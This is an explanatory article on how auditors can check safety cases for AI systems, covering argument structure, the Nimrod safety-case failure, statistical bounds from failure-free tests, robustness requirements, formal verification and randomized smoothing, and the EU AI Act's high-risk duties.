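# Auditability of safety cases for deployed AI systems

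## What a safety case is and what an auditor does with it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft in Britain have written safety cases for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies have begun to write them too. An auditor has to decide whether the evidence supports the company's claims about its system. How well the auditor can judge this depends on how the company words its claims, what kind of evidence it offers and how much of the system the auditor may see.

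### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of fact that bears on the claim, such as a test result or a maintenance log. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Authors are most tempted to leave out the argument, because a large set of test reports can seem to need no explanation.

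An example helps. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe a satellite that carries a neural network for spotting wildfires. The network reads each image as the satellite passes over and sends the position of any fire to a ground station, which alerts the emergency services. Its engineers identified two hazards: the services might miss a real fire, or they might drive out to one that does not exist. They set numbers against both. A small argument tree using those numbers could run as follows (the items of evidence are illustrative):

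- **Top claim:** the alert system is acceptably safe for use over the chosen region.
- **Argument:** the system is acceptably safe if it keeps each known hazard under control.
  - **Claim 1:** the system does not cause the services to miss fires.
    - The network identifies at least 95% of the active fires that the satellite captures. *Evidence:* results on images in which analysts have already marked the fires.
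    - The position it reports lies within 200 metres of the fire. *Evidence:* a comparison with surveyed positions.
    - The services hear of a fire within three hours of its start. *Evidence:* timed records from a trial.
  - **Claim 2:** the system raises no more false alarms than the present alert service, which averages 52 a month. *Evidence:* monthly counts from the same trial.
- **Assumption:** the engineers have found every serious hazard.

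An auditor can question three things even in a tree this small. The 95% figure covers only fires that the satellite captures, so it excludes any fire that burns out between two passes. The limit of 52 false alarms is precise, but it is acceptable only if the present service's record is. No evidence in the tree supports the assumption.

Engineers often draw such trees in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, now in its third version (2021). A rectangle holds a goal, which is GSN's term for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that splits a goal into smaller ones, and a circle holds a solution, which points to an item of evidence. Separate symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications. Arrows show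 which element supports which, and they may not form a loop, because a goal would then support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal means the author has not developed that line of argument.

The notation mainly helps an auditor see gaps. Anyone can trace a branch down to see whether it ends in evidence, and can quickly pick out the assumptions. But SCSC warns that using the notation does not make an argument true, so the auditor still has to check whether the reasoning in each branch is sound.

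ISO 15026-2, the part of ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) that covers assurance cases, specifies what an assurance case must record but not how to draw it. An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but can also argue for other properties, such as security or reliability. It has a main field for the top claim and its argument, an evidence field, and a report field that introduces the case. Each item of evidence must include the document or data itself, the scope in which it applies, its uncertainty and its assumptions, so a test report with no stated scope is incomplete even if its results are good. Uncertainty includes both the accuracy of the measurement and the credibility of whoever supplied it.

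ISO/IEC/IEEE set no requirement on the quality of a safety case's contents. One of their sample claims is that a memory board fails less than once in a thousand years of operation. Another is that a safety panel considers all hazards appropriately managed. Both are well formed, but an auditor who confirms the second learns only what the panel thinks, and the hazards may still be poorly managed.

### Where safety cases come from, and how one failed

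Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire eight years earlier. Habli and colleagues trace their spread to other industries after later disasters: to railways after the King's Cross escalator fire and the Clapham derailment, to offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion, and to high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. This spread reflected a change in how regulators worked. Instead of prescribing each measure, the regulator sets a goal, and the operator, who knows the plant best, has to show how it meets that goal. Nuclear inspectors still work this way. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), they look for a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence, and the site licence requires the operator to produce an adequate case for any operation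 that may affect safety.

The armed forces also adopted the method, and the best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an ageing reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, because fuel had reached a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, wrote in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the £400,000 safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and that a careful one would have prevented the accident. The consultancy Aerossurance reproduces the passage in *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

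According to the Nimrod review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was one of these. The company nevertheless gave the impression at handover meetings that the work was complete. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at the fleet's home base had contributed to the case, and very few people there knew it existed. Everyone involved had more or less assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been flying for 30 years.

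The Nimrod Review found that auditors of military safety cases tended to examine the process that had produced a case rather than its substance. The railways had the same problem. A former railway inspector told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The Nimrod safety case would probably have failed a careful audit of either kind. A clerk could have counted the open entries in the hazard log, and someone who knew the aircraft could have seen that a bay containing fuel and a 400-degree pipe had no fire suppression.

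Haddon-Cave was wary of GSN too. He had seen charts that were yards long. The top box already contains the claim that the system is safe, so an author can easily end up reasoning towards it. He still called safety cases invaluable, but he wanted the people who operate a system to help write them. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would look for what could go wrong. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA, now covers the pitfalls of the Nimrod safety case in its manual for authors, *MASSC Issue 3*.

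Industries have long used safety cases, but whether this makes them safer is less certain than the long use suggests. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that critics have found little robust evidence of their effect as a form of regulation, and that industries have adopted them largely because the idea looks sensible.

### Testing, auditing and kinds of evidence

An auditor judges, against stated criteria, whether the evidence supports the claim. Measurements from tests are only one of the things the auditor weighs. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that an audit has to be systematic and independent. Audits that companies carry out on themselves are weakest on independence. An internal team can catch faults before release, but outsiders give its findings little credit, partly because companies rarely share them.

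An outside auditor may run new tests, repeat the developer's tests, or run none. In each case, the auditor looks for sources of doubt in the safety case. ISO/IEC/IEEE name the main ones: the inference from supporting claims to the claim above them, the context in which the argument is meant to apply, and the relevance and trustworthiness of the evidence. A safety case can fail on any of these even when the developer's test results are accurate.

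Evidence about an AI system may concern its behaviour, the process around it or its internal workings. Behavioural evidence consists of measurements of what the system does in tests or in use, such as the share of marked fires that the network finds in the satellite example. Process evidence consists of documents, records and interviews showing that a procedure exists and that people followed it, such as a log in which two analysts each signed for the marking of every test image. Such a log can be complete and authentic even if the procedure does nothing for safety. The audits that Haddon-Cave criticised had this problem. Internal evidence comes from the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate computations it performs on a given input). It might show that the network responds to roads that happen to run near fires in the training images,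 and hardly at all to smoke.

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence in them more finely, into seven categories. The right-hand column below follows the qualities they ask for, except in the last row, which gives a check that interpretability researchers commonly use.

| Category | Example | What an auditor checks |
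|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour | Whether the tests represent real use and others can repeat them |
| Comparative | An error rate no higher than that of people doing the same task | Whether the comparison is fair and any difference is statistically significant |
| Risk-based | A simulation that estimates the likelihood of a harm over many random runs | The assumptions, and how well the model fits real data |
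| Expert-derived | A Delphi study, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds | The range of expertise, and how openly the experts state their uncertainty |
| Formal | A proof that the software can never call a tool outside an approved list | Whether the model in the proof matches the system as built |
| Operational | Logs from a system in service | Whether the records are recent, authentic and tied to the right version |
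| Mechanistic | A trace of the internal features that lead a model to refuse a request | Whether altering those features changes the behaviour |

In practice, authors rely heavily on the evidence in the top row. Lee and colleagues list about forty studies that explicitly use empirical evidence and six that use mechanistic evidence. At most a tenth of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after release. This gap is a problem for anyone auditing a system already in use, who would most like to have records from that use.

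### What the auditor may see

What an auditor can check also depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the system and sees only its outputs, which is enough to repeat a behavioural test or run a new one that the developer has not prepared for. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the model's weights and activations for internal evidence, and use them to search much more efficiently for inputs that make the model fail. Outside-the-box access covers documents, source code, training data, and often staff. An auditor can have one kind of access without another, such as every document but no way to query the model, or the reverse.

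A black-box auditor can use a fresh set of labeled images to directly test the claim that the satellite's network finds 95% of fires. But only someone with access to the training data can check whether the developer's own figure came from images used to train the network.

Organisations that deploy AI, such as hospitals and government offices, often lack this access themselves and so cannot give it to an auditor. Many applications run on a proprietary model that another company maintains and, as Lee and colleagues point out, may change without notice.

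### Turning a requirement into a claim

An auditor cannot check the requirements in laws and standards until they are made specific. For example, "The system shall be robust" is neither true nor false until someone decides what the system should be robust to and how robust it should be. The auditor needs to know which version of which system is meant, the condition under which it has to work, the measure, and the acceptance criterion, meaning the result set in advance that counts as a pass.

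Habli and colleagues describe a method that supplies most of this for image classifiers. Domain experts choose disturbances that matter in practice, here haze, poor contrast and blur. Engineers then apply each one to the test images at increasing strength, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the classifier fails. In a comparison of several networks, accuracy fell at different rates, and the best network in light haze was not the best in heavy haze. A comparison of robustness therefore has to name the condition. For the satellite, a checkable version of the requirement might read: version 2.1 of the fire detector, on images of the chosen region with simulated haze of strength up to 0.4, identifies at least 95% of the fires that analysts have marked. An auditor can determine whether the detector meets this requirement. The claim that 0.4 covers the haze the region actually gets is separate and needs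 weather records as evidence.

The acceptance criterion is the part of a safety case that authors most often leave vague. Lee and colleagues found many claims of the form "no worse than" some baseline, with no numerical limit and no account of whether anyone had assured the baseline. In a medical example from Habli and colleagues, an AI system recommended doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It proposed a sudden large change of dose in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made such a change in 3%. The engineers then penalised these jumps during training, and the figure fell to 8%. This is a big improvement on a well-defined measure, but the example includes no limit set beforehand, so nobody can tell from the numbers whether 8% is a pass.

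A safety case is flawed if it sets a criterion without a clear measure. In an illustrative argument from Lee and colleagues, an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the threshold is 0.25. Any auditor can confirm that 0.18 is less than 0.25, but the comparison is meaningless without an explanation of what the score measures.

### What a run of tests without failures shows

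Many claims about AI are essentially claims that some kind of failure is rare, and the evidence is often a long run of tests in which it never happened. A simple formula measures how strongly such a run supports the claim.

Let p be the chance that the system fails on a single trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. So look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

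(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. Hence n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than this, the tests would have turned up at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%. An auditor who has seen none can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n. (The 95% describes the method, which gives a wrong bound at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system lies below the bound.)

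For 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Solving the equation exactly gives 0.0998%, so the approximation error is negligible.

This method can support modest claims with few trials. The satellite's 95% target needs only 59 marked fires without a miss. A claim of less than one failure in a million needs about three million trials without a failure, so testing alone can seldom support a claim about rare disasters. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%, and a test plan that allows for one failure needs roughly 4,750 trials to reach 0.1%. The testers have to choose the plan before they begin, because adding trials after a bad result until the bound meets the target invalidates the calculation.

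All of this depends on three assumptions, and an auditor usually spends more time on them than on the arithmetic. Lee and colleagues give a similar warning about statistical arguments in AI safety cases generally.

The trials must be independent. Suppose testers write 30 prompts for a chatbot and have a program reword each one 100 times. This produces 3,000 trials, but a model that handles one wording of a prompt will probably handle the other 99. In the worst case, the run provides only as much evidence as 30 independent trials, and the bound is about 10%.

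The trials must also resemble real use. A test with no failures on cloudless images bounds the failure rate only for cloudless images. Realistic tests are harder to design for language models, because their behaviour changes with the prompt, the tools they can use and the way people work with them. A model that passed every test on its own may therefore fail inside a product. To judge whether the tests are realistic, an auditor has to compare them with records of real use, which black-box access does not provide.

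Finally, the bound applies only to the version tested, so the system must not change afterwards. Aircraft software stays fixed after certification, but AI developers retrain their models and connect them to new tools, and robotaxi operators such as Waymo can send new software to cars already on the road. After such a change, the old 3,000 trials count only if someone can show that the change did not affect the tested behaviour. Otherwise the testers have to run the trials again.

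## A catalogue of requirements for auditing robustness

An AI system is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. Laws require this only in broad terms. For example, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) compiled 44 requirements in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* to work out what an auditor would have to examine. They call these meta-requirements because each describes what any audit method should cover without specifying the method.

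The catalogue separates two kinds of robustness. Non-adversarial robustness concerns changes that nobody intends, such as noise, blur, poor light, a worn sensor, or data that differ from the training data. Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and a claim about it needs a threat model, meaning assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do. An audit has to state which kind it covers, because a classifier that tolerates a lot of random noise may still fail on a much smaller change that an attacker chose.

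### From 2,890 records to 44 requirements

Owotogbe and colleagues at the Jheronimus Academy of Data Science in the Netherlands began by searching the academic literature, which returned 2,890 records. Two researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts and read 606 papers in full, of which 74 passed the eligibility and quality checks. The team then extracted passages on how to scope, run and report an assessment, grouped them, and wrote 43 requirements in 16 categories.

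The search terms shaped the catalogue by admitting only papers that mentioned practitioners, developers, engineers or stakeholders, and also an interview or a survey. This excluded irrelevant papers, but the team accepts that it may also have excluded technical work on robustness. The catalogue does lean towards organisational matters, with eight requirements on standards and governance and only one covering all stress testing of the model.

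In July and August 2026 the team invited 1,720 people it had found on GitHub and LinkedIn to rate the 43 requirements from 1 to 5. It kept 128 of the 143 responses, which gave 5,504 ratings, and 81.20% of these were a 4 or a 5. A requirement counted as "strongly supported" if its median rating was at least 4 and at least 75% of respondents agreed with it. The only two that fell short were giving priority to the stakeholders most exposed to failures (71.88% agreement) and changing the training to make a model more robust (73.44%).

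This is weak evidence that the catalogue is right. Of the respondents, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and 40% had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. Only 42 of the 128 reported having done such work. It is also hard to disagree that an audit should check data quality or document its findings, and the team concedes that respondents may have favoured statements that sound desirable. Agreement ranged from about 72% to 88% across the requirements, so the ratings barely distinguish essential requirements from optional ones. Nobody has yet tried the catalogue in a real audit, or checked whether two auditors using it would reach the same conclusion. Deloitte, which sells audit services, partly funded the research but, according to the paper, had no say in the design, analysis or decision to publish.

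The respondents' written comments were more useful than their ratings. One warned against "a conflation of auditing with engineering". Under two of the rated items, the audit would "apply" fixes to the data or the training. In the final catalogue, the auditor instead assesses whether the developer's fixes work, so auditors don't have to judge their own repairs. The respondents therefore rated an earlier wording of these two items.

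The 44th requirement also came from the comments. Two respondents pointed out that a system may depend on models, datasets, software or cloud services from suppliers who will not let an auditor inspect them. Under the new requirement, the auditor must identify these components, assess how a failure or change in each could affect the system, and state how the missing access limits the conclusion. A bill of materials, which lists a product's software components or its models and datasets, helps with the first step. It does little for the second, because an auditor cannot tell how a component behaves from its name and version number, even if they are correct. The third step is therefore the most important, because a customer who reads that the auditor could not examine the underlying model at least knows what the audit left out. The team added this requirement after the survey, so no one has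 rated it.

### Tests, documents and judgement

Owotogbe and colleagues group their requirements by subject. The table below instead sorts twelve of them by the kind of evidence that could show whether each is met, which is more useful to an auditor.

| Settled mainly by | Requirement | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| A test | Probing with defined stressors | Whether the model meets the acceptance criterion under each stated disturbance |
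| A test | Fixes made in training | Whether the failure is rarer after retraining, under the same conditions |
| A test | Fixes applied to outputs | Whether failures fall when, say, the system withholds uncertain answers |
| A document | Access policy | Whether it lists what the auditor may inspect, and for how long |
| A document | Logging | Whether records show inputs, outputs, model version, settings and alerts |
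| A document | Data provenance | Whether the source, labelling and processing of each dataset are on record |
| A document | Intended use | Whether the developer has stated the task, the users and the unsuitable uses |
| A document | Report contents | Whether the report gives the claim, methods, evidence, limits and open problems |
| Judgement | Data coverage | Whether the test data include every condition that matters |
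| Judgement | Trade-offs | Whether a gain in robustness is worth a loss in accuracy, fairness or privacy |
| Judgement | Cause of a failure | Whether the proposed cause explains the failure better than its rivals |
| Judgement | Explainability | Whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is faithful enough to rely on |

Some requirements can be checked in more than one way. An auditor can confirm from a document that logs exist, but a better check is to pick a past incident and try to reconstruct it from the logs. If the logs omit the model version, the attempt will fail even though the logging policy looks complete.

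Measurement also helps with the last four rows, but it isn't enough. An auditor can count how many test images show snow, but counting won't reveal a condition that nobody thought to list. A before-and-after comparison may show that a fix lowers accuracy on clear images by two points, but someone still has to decide whether that loss is acceptable.

The causes of failures are harder to establish. Suppose a classifier fails on photographs of cows at the beach, and its developer suspects that it relies on grass to recognize cows. The auditor can paste the same cows onto grass and see whether accuracy recovers. If it does, that supports the developer's explanation, though the pasting may also have changed the lighting or removed a distracting horizon. Some software highlights the pixels behind a decision, but Owotogbe and colleagues warn that such explanations can be unstable or misleading,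 and that an auditor should not treat them as proof of what caused a failure.

### A classifier under noise

Even a requirement that a test can settle needs care. Owotogbe and colleagues give the example of a classifier that must keep a stated accuracy on images with Gaussian noise of a stated severity. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Suppose the acceptance criterion is 90% accuracy, and the classifier gets 910 of 1,000 noisy images right.

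The observed accuracy is 91%, which looks like a pass. But the claim is about all images of this kind, and another 1,000 would have given a slightly different figure. The usual approximate 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n images is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.91 and n = 1,000, the square root is about 0.009 and the margin is about 0.018, so the interval runs from about 89.2% to 92.8%. Because this includes values below 90%, the test does not yet support the claim, but it does not refute it either.

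Some auditors would use only a lower bound, as in the 3/n rule for runs without failures. At 95% confidence, that bound is about 89.5%, so the verdict is the same.

With 1,000 images, the classifier would have needed 918 correct answers for the whole interval to lie at or above 90%. At an observed accuracy of 91%, the test would have needed about 3,150 images to narrow the interval enough. A careful planner would use more, because a classifier whose true accuracy is 91% has only an even chance of scoring 91% or better in any one test. With roughly 6,400 images, its chance of passing rises to about 80%.

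Whether the system passes also depends on how the developer worded the criterion. If the criterion is "at least 90% on this test set", a score of 910 out of 1,000 passes and the interval is irrelevant, but the claim covers only those 1,000 images.

### What the noise test leaves open

Even if a larger test supports the claim, the classifier may perform much worse on some groups of images than on average. Its 910 correct answers on the original 1,000 images, for example, could include only 70 of 100 images from an older camera and 840 of the other 900, or 93.3%. The catalogue has auditors compare results across the groups that matter to the claim, which they can do here only if the data record which camera took each picture.

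Like the satellite's haze requirement, the result covers only the stated disturbance and the version tested, so blur, fog and heavier noise each need a separate test. Owotogbe and colleagues call for reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, such as retraining or the discovery of a new attack. One respondent objected to reassessment after every minor change. The objection seems reasonable, but it requires someone to judge which changes are minor.

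The model is also only one part of the product. If the deployed application compresses each photograph before the model receives it, a test that feeds noisy images straight to the model skips a step that could make the noise worse. One respondent said failures are "rarely isolated to the model". The catalogue therefore requires auditors to reproduce selected failures across the data, software, infrastructure and human steps, and to list any interactions they could not test.

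Attackers are the largest omission. Random noise pushes pixels in all directions, so many of its effects cancel out, but an attacker can choose every change to push the model towards the wrong answer. Testers can imitate known attacks, but *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a long cycle of new defences and new attacks. Developers trained models to withstand single-step attacks, attackers moved to several steps, and the next defence was defeated too. Passing every attack in a test suite shows only that a model resists those attacks. An auditor needs a proof to rule out all attacks of a given size, including ones that nobody has invented.

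### Proofs about every input in a region

Formal verification provides such proofs. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, a test checks one input, while a proof covers every input in a specified region. The most studied property is local robustness. A network that classifies an image x₀ correctly is locally robust at x₀ if it gives the same class to every image whose distance from x₀ is at most ε, where ε is a small number.

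When distance means the largest change to any single pixel value, ε = 2/255 allows each value to move by up to two of the 255 brightness steps. Even this small region contains far too many images to test one by one.

Verifiers instead calculate limits on what the network can output. The simplest method passes ranges through the network layer by layer. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, so each of these lies between −2 and 2. The next layer computes z = y₁ + y₂. Adding the two ranges gives −4 to 4, but x₂ cancels out, so z equals 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2.

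The calculated range is too wide because the method does not account for y₁ and y₂ depending on the same inputs. It is still safe, since it always contains the true range. The method would prove a safety limit of z ≤ 5, but for z ≤ 3 it would return "unknown", even though the network never exceeds that limit. Better methods track how each value depends on the original inputs, and they find the exact range in this example.

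When the result is "unknown", a verifier can split the region into smaller pieces and try each one. In principle, this always leads to an answer for networks built from ReLU units, a common type that turns negative values into zero. But the problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Memory is also a limit, because standard tools have to fit large tables of numbers onto a single graphics processor.

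### How far verification scales

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the winning tool in this annual competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters, the same maximum as the year before (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Most of the networks were far smaller. The two vision transformers, which use the same kind of architecture as language models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible.

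The high success rate partly reflects which problems people submitted. A harder set came from six image classifiers that developers had trained to be provable. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one of them classified 83.54% of ordinary test images correctly. For 66.04%, the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value would alter the answer. It ran out of time on another 6.58%, even with 1,000 seconds for each image, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified 57.19% of ordinary images correctly and had proofs for 35.49%. Training for the larger region lowered ordinary accuracy by about 26 points, a trade-off that the catalogue leaves to judgement.

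An auditor also has to ask whether the verifier itself is correct. The organisers counted 94 incorrect answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They found none from Vibecheck, the runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but an answer of "proved" is harder to check because the tools do not yet have to supply a proof that other software could confirm. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal. Until then, an auditor relying on a "proved" result would do well to repeat it with a second tool.

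Outside the competition, researchers have applied verification to a few larger or more practical models. *Veriphi* (2026) covers a model with 105.8 million parameters that plans how to assign transport frames for aircraft parts to flights, storage racks and production schedules. The verifier proved robustness to changes of 5% in the problem's numbers for four of the ten problems sampled. It took under three seconds per problem on average, so speed was not an obstacle, but the developers of a planning system would also want to know whether the model is robust on the other six.

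Robustness can be proved for much larger networks if their designers limit how fast the output can change. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score f(x), and the score can change by at most K for each unit of distance in the input. Then no input change smaller than |f(x)|/K can flip the sign. With a score of 0.6 and K = 1, the classification is the same for every input less than 0.6 away. The check is fast because it doesn't require searching that region.

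Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used this approach to train image classifiers with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million. The approach works well only for networks built this way from the start, which limits its use in audits. For an ordinary network, the best available value of K is usually so large that the certified distance is almost zero.

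### Randomized smoothing

Most deployed classifiers were not designed to make proofs about them easy, but randomized smoothing can still produce a guarantee because it needs only the classifier's outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all, and returns the most common class. This procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. If the top class wins by a clear margin, a small change to the original image cannot alter the result, because the noisy copies of the changed image would look much like those of the original.

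Cullen and colleagues give the formula for the distance r within which the vote is safe:

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the top class's share of the vote, and p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, and r is about 0.64.

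Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. Within a distance of 0.64, an attacker could change a single value by 0.64, which is most of its range. The attacker could also spread the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet photograph, changing each by less than half a brightness step. The certificate rules out both attacks and any others within that distance.

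The noise test above estimates how often a classifier is right on noisy images. Smoothing instead uses noise to show that no change within a certain distance, whether random or deliberate, can alter the vote.

The guarantee is statistical because the shares come from a sample, which has to be large. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number at tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) introduces a method that replaces much of this sampling with calculation and makes certification nearly ten times faster on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

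An auditor should first check which classifier the company actually runs. As *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains, the guarantee holds for the smoothed classifier, not the original. A company that deploys the original and cites the certificate is giving evidence about a different system. Switching to the smoothed version can reduce accuracy, because ordinary networks classify noisy inputs poorly. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, an early smoothing method reached a certified accuracy of 10.6% with ordinary training and 55.7% with training on noisy images.

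### What a certificate leaves out

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates of all these kinds can create too much trust. A certificate shows that the classifier's answer will not change for nearby images, but that answer may be wrong. They imagine a useless classifier that gives every image the same class with the same confidence, and so earns a certificate for every image. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive a certificate, for the wrong class. An auditor should therefore ask for certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that also have a proof, because the share with a proof alone means little.

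The region that a certificate covers matters just as much. These certificates limit how much pixel values may change. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixel values by a large amount, though people can still easily recognise the picture, and most certificates do not cover such rotations. They also do not cover backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training.

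For language models, even choosing a region is difficult. Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change in brightness, and a proof about all texts up to a given length would have to cover too many of them. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier with only black-box access may have to try every text in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts just ten tokens long. A proof is practical only for a set of texts with a simple formal structure, such as those that fit a fixed template.

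One set of problems in the 2026 competition shows what is feasible for now. It uses small networks that classify sentences, for example by recognising when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Researchers reworded each sentence in many ways, used a language model to convert each version into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing the results. The verifier had to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A successful proof covers the network, which has about 4,000 parameters, but not the language model that produced the numbers or any rewording that lands outside the box.

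## Transparency and oversight requirements in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, sets no rules for most systems, and places its heaviest duties on the ones it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. The company that puts such a system on the market is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is the deployer.

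Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance with all of them. This is close to requiring a safety case, but the Act does not require the provider to spell out the argument.

### What Articles 9 to 15 require

The table gives the main duty in each article and evidence that an assessor could reasonably accept. The Act itself rarely specifies the evidence.

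| Article | Main duty | Evidence an assessor could accept |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Find foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable | A hazard log with a test for each hazard, and results set against thresholds chosen beforehand |
| 10, data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible | Records of each dataset's origin, counts for each group of people, and a fresh check of a sample of labels |
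| 11, documentation | Write a technical file before sale and keep it current | A complete file that matches the version in use |
| 12, logging | Record events automatically throughout the system's life | A past incident that the assessor can reconstruct from the logs |
| 13, transparency | Give deployers instructions that let them interpret and use the output properly | Instructions whose stated accuracy and limits agree with the test results |
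| 14, human oversight | Enable people to understand, monitor, override and stop the system | A working stop control, and a trial in which overseers face known errors |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and keep to it | Error rates with intervals, tests under stated disturbances, and attempted attacks |

For a few systems, the Act's requirements are specific enough to check one by one. When software identifies people at a distance, for example from street cameras, its logs must record when each use began and ended, which database it searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

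Other requirements leave much more to the assessor's judgment. Suppose an assessor rechecks 400 randomly chosen labels in a training set and finds 12 wrong. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 4.7%. The assessor cannot tell from Article 10 whether that is low enough.

Article 9 requires providers to test against acceptance criteria, in the form of metrics and "probabilistic thresholds", that they defined in advance. The provider chooses the thresholds, which only have to be appropriate to the system's purpose. A CV sorter that wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants would pass if its provider had set a limit of 6% but fail if the limit were 4%. An assessor who thinks 6% is too lenient has to dispute the threshold, since the test result is correct.

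### Who does the checking

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to put it through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself by reviewing its own quality management and technical file. It then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. No outsider has to read the file before the system is sold, though an authority can ask for it later.

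Notified bodies, independent organisations designated by member states, carry out outside assessments. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), biometric systems are the only Annex III systems in which they currently have a role. Even then, the provider may assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Verma and colleagues therefore overstate the role of notified bodies when they describe them as evaluating systems for hiring, education and law enforcement.

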